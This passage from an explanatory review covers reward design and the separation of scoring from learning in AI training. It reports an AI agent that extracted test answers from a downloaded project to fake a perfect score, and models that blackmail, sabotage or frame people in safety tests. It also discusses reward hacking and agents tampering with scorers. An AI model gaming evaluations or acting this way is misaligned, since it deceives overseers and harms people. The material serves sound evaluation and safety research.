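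### When weak tests reward wrong programs

A rising reward can also mislead when the scorer accepts wrong answers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) calls a test suite leaky when it passes wrong programs. Such a suite rewards those programs but doesn't leak labels.

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with an average of 3.1 tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds an average of 105.4 tests per task. Zhang trained a Qwen2.5 coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks for 400 steps of GRPO. Five runs used the original tests for the reward, five used the additional tests, and everything else was identical. Zhang then measured skill on 292 held-out tasks, always with the additional tests.

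The runs with weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the runs with strong tests, but did only 0.20 points worse on the held-out tasks. Comparing training rewards alone would have suggested that the weak tests had produced the better model.

A small difference could mean only that there were too few runs to detect a larger one. Zhang therefore preregistered, before collecting any data, that the loss of skill would count as acceptably small only if the experiment could rule out a loss of 1.5 points or more at 95% confidence. The upper limit on the loss was 0.75 points, so the result passed.

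That limit means the weak tests did little damage in absolute terms, but the damage could still be large relative to what training achieved. Both sets of runs improved by only about two points over the untrained model on the held-out tasks. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and a loss of just under 1.5 points would be most of it.

### Predicting where the false positives fall

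Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and ran both test suites on them. Among the programs that pass a task's original tests, leakiness is the share that fail the additional ones. If ten programs pass the three original tests and four of those fail the additional tests, the task's leakiness is 40%.

This number was a good predictor of which tasks would reward wrong programs. Its rank correlation with the share of false positives during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean the two ranked the tasks identically. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Two other models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

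Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and confirmed that 47.6% of the programs were actually wrong. Others failed because of faults in the larger test suite, invalid inputs or time limits. So part of the 8.37-point difference comes from strong tests that are too strict, and a team that replaces its weak tests should audit the new ones too.

The false positives seem to have been mistakes the models already made before training. Untrained models wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 400 steps. Zhang also ran the other two models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the Llama experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

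How GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why the damage was small. When a group contains both correct programs and false positives, they all get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong ones. Wrong programs are the only ones rewarded when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass.

These results don't show that weak tests are safe in general, because the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the programs were short, and the training runs were brief. A more capable model might pass three tests in ways these models never tried, and longer training would give it more chances to be rewarded for them. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which planted, systematic false positives had effects ranging from a plateau to a collapse.

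### Training on cases like the test

A learner can solve new problems of the same kind and still have learned something too narrow. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Anthropic's safety training, where the skill was behaving well under temptation. In the tests, a model works as an agent in a fictional company and has an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

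The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers used about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well as training examples. They mostly used supervised learning, but report similar effects when they used the same scenarios with rewards. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

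| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons explained | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About the same as with 85 million |

The last two rows look equally good on these tests. Anthropic also has an automated audit that tests for misbehaviour in a much wider range of situations. Training on similar scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on advice did best of the models compared.

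The models had learned from text collected before Anthropic published the test scenarios, and the training scenarios were new, so contamination can't explain the narrow result. The training evidently taught good behaviour in a particular type of story. The problem showed up on a different measure, but new scenarios of that type couldn't have revealed it.

A second measure may show no improvement because it is insensitive. Here, the advice data did improve the audit results, so the audit can detect progress. Anyone who uses a second measure needs similar evidence that it can do so.

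Models that Anthropic released show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike Claude Opus 4.5, trained on scenarios like the tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from those it had trained on. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues also used documents and stories to teach models about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. A model could learn to recite such a document without acting on it. Models that remembered the constitution better also answered open questions about values better and blackmailed less often in the test. This correlation is weak evidence, because more training data would improve both memory and behaviour. Training on the documents and stories also reduced the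 blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which is stronger evidence because they weren't aimed at the test scenarios.

The researchers think the advice data worked because it teaches reasons as well as actions. That fits the table, where adding reasons to similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The quality of the answers may therefore have mattered more than the type of question.

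### Which control rules out which explanation?

Suppose a team trains a model with correct labels and its score on a public benchmark rises by 20 points. Three explanations are that the model learned from the labels, that training brought out an existing habit, or that it recalled leaked answers. Four controls give different results depending on which is true:

| Control | If it learned from the labels | If it used an existing habit | If it recalled leaked answers |
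|---|---|---|---|
| Give the untrained model a better prompt | Little change | Most of the gain appears | Some of the gain may appear |
| Train with random rewards | Little or no gain | Often a gain | Often a gain |
| Train a second model family | Usually a gain | A gain only if it has the habit | A gain only if it saw the answers |
| Test on fresh problems | The gain remains | The gain remains if the habit still helps | The gain disappears |

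*Spurious Rewards* recommends the second and third of these, random rewards and several model families, as routine checks. Testing a second family can reveal that a gain is peculiar to one model, but not why. Unlike Llama, Qwen2.5-Math both recalls MATH-500 and is good at using Python without running it, so either difference could explain why Llama fails to improve.

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, which shows how much the model can gain without any information from the labels. Correct labels raised it by 29.1 points, but the 7.7-point difference doesn't measure exactly how much mathematics they taught the model, because the two kinds of training may reach similar scores in different ways. With correct labels, the model's use of Python rose and then fell as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language, whereas with random rewards its use of Python stayed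 high.

Fresh problems are the best test for recall, but only if they resemble the old ones in everything except their answers. RandomCalculation replaced competition problems with pure arithmetic, so it changed the task as well. The MATH-500 questions with different numbers would be a closer match. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in common benchmark questions change, which is evidence against it storing only final answers. But when they retold the questions as different stories, the model stopped using Python.

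A model that remembers a method for one type of problem and can apply it to new numbers has a real but narrow skill. To see whether random rewards strengthen this skill or only the memory of answers, researchers could train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and test it on three versions of MATH-500: the original, one with new numbers and one with new stories. If the gain appeared only on the original, the model would have been recalling answers. If the gain also appeared with new numbers but not with new stories, that would suggest the model remembered a method.

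## Can a reward be fitted too closely to one learning method?

Random rewards raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models but rarely helped Llama models, so whether a reward works can depend on the model being trained. It can also depend on the training algorithm and its settings. This complicates the advice in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard reinforcement learning textbook that you should use the reward to tell the agent what you want achieved, "not how you want it achieved". For 17 × 24, that means giving a reward of 1 for the correct answer, 408, and 0 for anything else, with nothing extra for writing down the carries.

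A reward given only for success is identical to the designer's true measure of success, but a beginner may make many attempts without receiving any of it. Designers therefore often train on a different reward, which is also given for signs of progress, and use the true measure only to judge the result. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto add a bonus for exploring in one of their examples.

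### When a reward counts as overfitted

Booth and colleagues adapt their definition from supervised learning. A reward is overfitted to the methods used in designing it if another reward does worse with those methods but better on average across a wider range. "Better" always refers to the true measure. Here is an invented example for the arithmetic learner, whose designer worked only with GRPO and groups of eight:

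| Training method | Reward with a bonus for carries | Reward for the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of eight | 70% | 60% |
| GRPO, groups of 64 | 65% | 72% |
| PPO | 40% | 66% |
| Average | 58% | 66% |

The bonus is overfitted, but a team that only ever uses groups of eight loses nothing by keeping it. The overfitting matters when the team changes its method, others reuse the reward, or somebody uses the reward to compare GRPO with PPO.

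### A world with food and water

Booth and colleagues ran their experiments in a small grid adapted from Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating prevents hunger for one step, but it works only if the agent is at the food and isn't thirsty. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Success is the number of steps without hunger, so the agent has to drink even though drinking doesn't directly add to its score.

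A reward in this world consists of four numbers. One expert in the study proposed these:

| State | True measure | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | +0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | +1.0 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over the whole episode, without ever eating, even though the best state gets the highest reward and the worst gets the lowest.

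Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent makes a successful trip. It earns 2.7 on the way there and 10 for eating ten times. Then it gets thirsty and loses 9 on the way back, which leaves 3.7 for 28 steps. Staying at the water would have earned 8.4 in the same time. Most trips would go worse, because the agent has only a 39% chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is therefore to stay at the water forever, which gives a success score of zero.

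*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a check that could catch this mistake by comparing a person's preferences between behaviours with the preferences that the reward implies. Here, a person would choose the trip, but the reward would favour the water. The check relies on people reporting their preferences accurately.

### Rankings that change with the settings

To measure how often rewards overfit, Booth and colleagues allowed nine possible values for each of the four numbers. They excluded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained agents on each reward using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of every action.

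They varied two settings. The learning rate controls how much each experience changes the estimates. The discount factor, γ, controls how much future rewards count. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at γ = 0.99 and 11% at γ = 0.8.

They also compared Q-learning with PPO and two other algorithms that train neural networks, A2C and DDQN. This was much slower, so they used only 107 rewards, all written by the experts in their study. They ranked the rewards by true success under each method, then compared each pair of rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

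| Comparison | Rewards | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A tau of 0.07 means that the better of two rewards at the first discount factor has about a 53.5% chance of also being better at the second, barely above the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

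One reward produced 232,055 successful steps out of a million with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The difference was still large, but the first figures had exaggerated it because the researchers had picked the most extreme case.

Two features of the experiment may have made the rankings look less stable. The experiment counted success over all of training, so a reward that led slowly to an excellent policy could rank low. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, as well as how the agent learns. At γ = 0.5, food nine steps away keeps only 0.2% of its value, so even a tiny reward for drinking now can outweigh it. Changing the learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, but the tau for the learning rate was still only 0.11.

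In one comparison of 107 rewards, the true measure itself performed best with both PPO and A2C, which supports Sutton and Barto's advice.

### What the experts did

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 (92%) had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Six had judged their progress by plotting the total of the reward they were changing. Such a plot can rise just because the new reward gives more for the same behavior.

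In a separate study, 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water task. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the true measure, but 97% of participants added something to it.

For 53% of participants, the final reward failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout, the best policy under that reward fell short on the true measure. Many of these failures were easy to miss because they depended on the layout. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. The main cause was the same as for the stay-at-the-water reward. Most participants (83%) had chosen their numbers by ranking the states from worst to best, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over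 time.

The study also found that, of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward. One of them dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

The test for overfitting was looser than the formal definition. A reward counted as overfitted if a reward the participant had dropped beat it by 20,000 steps out of a million with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical final reward had to pass nine comparisons. The researchers didn't check whether the final reward was better under the participant's own algorithm and settings. The 68% figure shows that experts often discard rewards that would work better with a different algorithm or settings, but some experts may simply have chosen badly.

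### Bonuses that cancel out

Paying for progress, which is called reward shaping, doesn't have to change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, propose adding this bonus whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′:

bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential, a number that the designer gives each state as a guess at how promising it is. In the food-and-water world, it could be 5 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses are:

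| What happens in one step | Bonus |
|---|---|
| A thirsty agent drinks | 0.99 × 5 − 0 = +4.95 |
| The agent stays free of thirst | 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 |
| The agent becomes thirsty | 0.99 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| The agent stays thirsty | 0 |

The agent gets an immediate reward for drinking, which helps it discover that water is useful. But it gains nothing by staying at the water, and it pays the bonus back when it becomes thirsty. The best policy stays the same for this reason:

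1. With discounting, the first two bonuses are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
2. When we add them, γΦ(s₁) cancels. The same happens with every later state except the last.
3. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains.
4. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their order doesn't change.

For example, an agent that never becomes thirsty gets −0.05 at every step, for a discounted total of −5 if this continues forever. An agent that becomes thirsty in the first step and never drinks gets −5 at once.

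*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential has to be zero at the end of a finite episode. Otherwise, an agent could gain reward by finishing in a promising state without completing the task.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. A typical example is a bonus for moving closer to a goal with no penalty for moving away. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm found that a simulated cyclist given such a bonus learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

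The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly a learner finds it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding these bonuses affects learning in the same way as using the potential to set the learner's initial value estimates. The bonuses therefore give the learner a head start if the designer's guesses are good, but they can't fix a reward that was wrong to begin with.

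Under GRPO, the bonus would have no effect. Without discounting, it adds the same −Φ(s₀) to the total reward of every answer to a question, and GRPO removes this shared term when it subtracts the group average. The bonus of 0.1 per carry doesn't cancel, so it does affect GRPO but can also teach the learner to write pointless carries. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) describes a similar risk with partial credit for correct formatting. If a problem is hard but the format is easy, the model tends to pursue the format.

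However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successes in robotics have used simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee. Language models now write many of these rewards. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), the theorem does not cover two well-known systems of this kind, Eureka and Text2Reward, so a bad suggestion from the model can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that a bonus given at every step can let an agent earn more reward by delaying the end of the task.

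### The case for tuning reward and learner together

Barto also co-wrote the paper that introduced the food-and-water world, and its results contradict the textbook's advice. Singh and colleagues define the best reward as the one that leads a particular agent to the most success, averaged over the environments it may face. They tried 3,240 rewards on Q-learning agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Rewarding the agent only when it was not hungry, and giving it zero otherwise, worked very badly.

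The best reward also favoured drinking. A hungry agent got −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward that beat the best one based only on hunger also penalised thirst, but the penalty had to be small. When it was large, the agent spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too little.

An agent that could plan perfectly wouldn't need this penalty, because it would work out that drinking leads to eating, but a Q-learning agent has to discover the connection during a limited lifetime. The best training reward therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses, which someone writing down "what you want achieved" wouldn't consider.

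In a second experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Agents rewarded only for food learned nothing in that time. The best reward made opening boxes slightly attractive, so agents already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

If the best reward depends on the learner, it makes sense to search for good rewards and good settings at the same time. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested this on simulated robots with PPO and another algorithm, SAC (soft actor-critic). These are some of their median scores on the true measure, which was the distance walked or the amount of dirt wiped from a table:

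| Task and algorithm | Nothing tuned | Reward tuned | Settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wiping, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |

Tuning the settings and the reward weights together clearly helped with the humanoid robot, while tuning the settings alone achieved most or all of the gain on the other two tasks. On the humanoid, a search that tuned the settings but picked reward weights at random reached 5,112 with PPO and 5,913 with SAC. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting both vary, even without a sophisticated search for reward weights.

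Automated reinforcement learning, which uses programs to make design choices, usually settles the reward first and then tunes everything else. Based on their own results, Booth and colleagues similarly suggest that tuning everything together may work better.

### Does the same hold for language models?

Even a perfectly correct reward suits some learners better than others, since GRPO gets no signal from a learner whose attempts all fail. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend this point to reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. They prove that learning is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the learner is likely to write, even if it ranks those answers perfectly.

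In the main experiment, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on several rewards, with a strong reward model standing in for true human preferences. One reward ranked all answers exactly as the true one did but gave them scores that were closer together. It worked much worse than less accurate rewards with more widely spread scores. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one inaccurate reward improved the true score faster than training on the true score itself. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner, and the true score could fall again.

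Razin and colleagues then trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models. The best reward model varied with the language model being trained. This supports Singh and colleagues' view, though it concerns the fit between a reward and a language model. To test the fit between a reward and an algorithm, as Booth and colleagues did, researchers would have to train one language model on the same rewards under PPO and GRPO and compare how the rewards rank under each.

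The best reward may also change as the learner improves. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had to open a cabinet. A reward for partial progress worked best early on, and one closer to the actual task worked best later. Switching after a short warm-up gave a final success rate of 16.3%, compared with 2.2% for using the second reward throughout. Switching after a warm-up twice as long gave 8.9%. The results varied a lot between runs, and no single schedule was always best when a language model wrote the rewards.

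### What has to stay fixed

Tuning the reward to the learner seems reasonable as long as a separate measure defines success. All these experiments had one. Singh and colleagues counted steps without hunger whatever the reward was, and Dierkes and colleagues used distance walked only to compare finished policies. *MLREF* (2026), which uses language models to design rewards, includes such a measure in its problem definition. If the designer of the stay-at-the-water reward could also redefine success as steps without thirst, the failure would count as a perfect score.

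Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The second can change as often as needed. For example, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) adapts the reward to the learner's current policy but measures performance with the original reward. RLSD separates the two roles within a single update, using correctness to set the update's direction and the teacher to set only its size.

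A fixed measure is not enough if the search for a reward uses the same questions as the final test. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 rewards in five rounds. Each reward trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for 500 steps of GRPO on GSM8K's training questions. They ranked the rewards by the model's score on the 1,319 test questions and passed the ranking on to the next round. The best combination of rewards scored 0.795 on those same questions, compared with 0.609 for the three basic rewards alone. (The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.)

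Most of that gain is probably real. Judging by the reported confidence interval, picking the best of 50 equally good rewards would add only about 0.04 by luck. But the 0.795 is somewhat too high, and Ahmadi and colleagues could have avoided this by ranking the rewards on some of the training questions instead. Their search also used only one model and one algorithm, so the score doesn't show whether the rewards would work with other models or algorithms. The choice of rewards did matter for this model, because adding five rewards picked at random reduced the score to 0.047.

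The measure also has to cover the conditions in which people will use the skill. Many of the experts' rewards passed in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that for many tasks, even stating the true measure is difficult. A team that trains a model to give good advice may have only another reward model to judge it by, so the team can settle on a measure without knowing whether it is the right one.

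Tuning a reward for one algorithm can bias a comparison with another. Suppose a team tunes its reward for an algorithm with a new component, then removes the component and sees the score fall. The component may be useless, and the score may have fallen only because the reward was tuned for the version that had it. A fairer test would tune the reward separately for each version, with equal effort, or train both on the true measure.

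## How are scoring and learning kept apart in practice?

A fixed measure of success protects a project only if nobody can tune towards its answers. Teams prevent this tuning by splitting their labelled questions into separate sets, running the scorer where developers can't access it, and limiting what it returns.

### One project with 1,000 questions

Suppose a team wants a model that solves word problems such as "How many bottles fill 17 crates of 24?" Teachers have written 1,000 problems with answers. The team plans to try 40 training recipes with different rewards and settings, and keep the best.

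The team first writes down what counts as success, here the share of new problems that the model gets right at the first attempt. It also tries the scorer on awkward cases, to make sure that "408 bottles" passes and "about 400" fails. Then it divides the problems once, at random, keeping problems that differ only in wording or numbers in the same part:

| Part | Purpose | Who may read the labels | What the scorer sends back |
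|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 500 problems | Rewards during training | The scorer and the team | A reward for each attempt, and comments that don't state the answer |
| Search, 150 problems | Comparing the 40 recipes | Only the scorer | One total per recipe |
| Selection, 100 problems | Choosing among the five best recipes | Only the scorer | Five totals, after the search has ended |
| Final test, 250 problems | Measuring the chosen model | Only the scorer, with a file that a colleague outside the team keeps | One total, once |

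The model reads the search, selection and test problems to answer them, but it never trains on them. The team doesn't read them.

The scorer runs on another machine or in a separate container (an isolated software environment). It receives the model's answers and returns a number. The model's working folder contains no labels, project history or logs from other runs, and the model has no web access. These precautions largely follow the five rules from the recitation study.

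The later parts are necessary because picking the highest score favors lucky models. Suppose all 40 recipes produce models that solve 80% of such problems. If the models' errors are independent, the top scorer will get about 87% on the search problems, and the top scorer among the best five will then get about 85% on the selection problems. The winner's expected score is 80% only on the final test. Models from real recipes make many of the same mistakes, so their top scores are usually less inflated.

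With 250 problems, the final score has a margin of error of about 5 points. The team should also test the untrained model on the same problems, using its best prompt. If the team changes the recipe because the result is disappointing, those 250 problems become another search set, and the next model needs to be tested on new ones.

### AIRA_2 and the overfitting that was mostly noise

*AIRA_2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much like this, with AI agents in place of the team. Eight agents, each with its own GPU, write machine-learning programs for 30 Kaggle competitions. A coordinating program keeps all earlier solutions and gives each free agent one to improve, or sometimes two to combine, favouring high-scoring solutions.

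A competition's training labels are split into three parts, which stay the same in every run. The agents can read 80% of the labels, another 10% are used to calculate the search score, and the last 10% are used only to select the final program. The competition's test set is reserved for the final measurement. When an agent submits a program, the coordinator runs it in a separate container and returns only the search score. The system calculates the selection and test scores at the same time but hides them from the agents.

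Earlier agents of this kind had improved for some hours and then got worse, which researchers put down to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues recreated the older arrangement, in which agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. These are the average positions on the competition leaderboards, where 100 is the top:

| Time | Fixed splits, hidden labels, outside scoring | Agents score themselves |
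|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

The gap is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. (The figures in the paper's text are 13.0 and 18.4.) The standard errors are about 4 points, so the gap is clear, but the slight fall in the last column could be due to chance.

To find out whether the agents were overfitting to the search labels, the researchers chose the final program in two ways, by its search score and by its selection score, which used labels the search had not used. Test results kept improving over time under both methods, and the two differed only marginally. If the search had overfitted, the program with the best search score should have got worse on the test set over time, and choosing by selection score should have worked better. Even choosing by the test scores themselves would have gained only about 4 points.

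Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not memorised data. An agent that draws a new validation split each time will sometimes get an easy one, and a bug in its scoring code can produce a perfect score that misleads the rest of the search.

The experiment shows that the agents hardly overfitted to labels they couldn't see. It is weaker evidence about the older arrangement, because the new one fixed the split, hid the labels and took the scoring away from the agents all at once. Visible labels may have caused some of the damage, as they may have in Bertran and colleagues' experiments. A run with fixed splits and outside scoring but visible labels would help settle this.

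On this evidence, the team with 1,000 problems could probably add its 100 selection problems to the search set and lose little. It still needs the final test, because only unused problems can show whether the search score is trustworthy.

Hiding the labels also didn't help when the answers were available elsewhere. With the same set-up, AIRA_2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks, but when the researchers read the code, they found problems in five of the 11. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, the agent had downloaded the original project from the web, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with the published record of 0.78.

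### MELD and VibeTraining-Bench

Two systems from October 2026 keep the scorer away from the agents in similar ways but differ in what their final results mean.

*MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small team of models while it works on a task. One model assigns research directions, three others propose experiments, and the scores of the resulting programs serve as rewards for all four. Private evaluators run outside the agents' workspace, and the system restores the protected scoring files before each validation, so tampering with them would have no lasting effect. In the language-modelling task, the path to the validation text doesn't work inside the agents' environment, and the scorer reads the real file from outside it.

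In *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an agent has 16 or 24 hours to improve a 9-billion-parameter model. The agent can change the training data, the training code and, in two of the five tasks, the software through which the model acts. Grading runs in a separate container, and the agent has no access to outside networks.

| | MELD | VibeTraining-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback during the search | A score and messages from running the program | A score and a full record of each validation attempt |
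| Use of the scores | Choosing programs and training the agents | Choosing the next change |
| Reported result | The best held-out score during the search | One score on separate test tasks |

MELD's labels are well hidden, but its reported results are the best of many scores that were also used to train the agents. Tang and colleagues don't describe a further test on unused data, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. Competing systems had the same number of scored programs and the same evaluator, so the comparison is more reliable than the figures. MELD came first on 20 of 22 tasks, though some of these wins were near ties, such as 84.23% against 84.22% on a language task. Its lead on a driving task called MountainCar, 93.5 against 84.5, is harder to attribute to luck.

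A smaller experiment in the same paper kept 24 new proposals out of training. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an average of 10 of the 24 proposed strategies reached a high score, compared with 3 when the agents hadn't trained. The same evaluator had also supplied the training rewards. Reusing it matters less in a simulated game than on a fixed list of questions, because the game has no answer key to recover.

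VibeTraining-Bench can give agents detailed feedback on the validation tasks because those tasks don't count toward the final result. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra noticed in the records that its model was using the wrong version of Python. Correcting this raised the number of solved validation tasks from 45 to 55 out of 150, without further training. The rules forbid training on the validation tasks. If an agent did so anyway, its validation score would rise, but its test score might not.

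The final test also showed that a narrow validation lead can reverse. On tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-6 Astra's system solved 13 of 50 validation tasks and Kimi K3's solved 12, but on the test Astra's scored 13.5% and Kimi's scored 22.4%. Peng and colleagues note that the system with the best validation score often didn't get the best test score. One reason is that three of the five benchmarks take their validation tasks from a different source than their test tasks, so even a validation score earned without cheating would be an imperfect guide to the test score.

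### Leakage into a scorer that learns

In all these examples, the scorer is a program that follows fixed rules. If the scorer is a trained model, labels can leak into it too. A judge model that has learned the correct verdicts for a benchmark will look accurate on that benchmark but may misjudge new cases.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, built a judge for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. It reads the record of an attempt, looks up individual screenshots and rates the attempt on seven scales, such as how much of the task is complete. A small statistical model then combines the ratings into one score. The researchers identify three places where benchmark labels could get in:

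- The judge's training data could include benchmark tasks. They used 10,905 other tasks, none of which has the same goal as a task in the benchmarks or the reinforcement learning environments.
- The search for good prompts could favour wording that suits the benchmark. They scored one prompt against about 20 attempts that a person had rated, and another against about 1,000 descriptions that OpenAI's Codex had written.
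- The statistical model needs correct verdicts to learn how to combine the ratings. They fitted it on all three of the benchmarks that they then used to evaluate the judge.

The last of these is a real leak, and Wan and colleagues measured its effect by fitting the statistical model again on other data. The table gives F1 scores:

| Statistical model fitted on | AgentRewardBench | CUAStepBench | OmniGUIRewardBench |
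|---|---|---|---|
| All three benchmarks | 76.6% | 74.2% | 85.1% |
| All three, but never on the attempt it scores | 75.9% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| One other benchmark (the lower of two results) | 75.7% | 70.1% | 83.8% |

Keeping each attempt out of the fit changed little, and the score on CUAStepBench rose. The statistical model has only seven inputs, and a better rating can never lower its score, so it can memorise little about the verdicts. The 70.1% could come from a small leak or from verdicts on one benchmark not transferring perfectly to another.

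For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a second version of the judge on about 1,000 attempts marked by the benchmark's own rules. The same rules measured success on the test tasks, so the reward contained some information about the final measure. In one experiment with presentation software, they replaced this version with the one fitted without any such attempts. Test success fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still above the 30.4% from training on the rules themselves. The leak therefore doesn't explain the judge's advantage in that experiment.

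Two separate scorers can also reveal reward hacking as it happens. Wan and colleagues scored every training attempt with both the judge and the rules. With an older judge, CUAJudge, the share of attempts that passed rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but by only 5.1 according to the rules. With SeekJudge, the figures were 13.7 and 9.5. A widening gap is a good reason to read some of the attempts, though it doesn't show which scorer is wrong.

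### How Anthropic's automated researchers were judged

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same separation to whole benchmarks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce a fault such as deception or flattery in a small model. Five agents worked on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours.

| Measure | What the agents know | Role |
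|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks for the fault | Their names and the scores, but no test examples | Search |
| Three tests of general ability | A pass or fail | Rejecting methods that damage the model |
| One more benchmark for the fault | Nothing | Choosing among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit using long simulated conversations | Not used in the search | Final test |

The search score is the geometric mean of a method's progress on each benchmark, where progress is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fitting only one benchmark.

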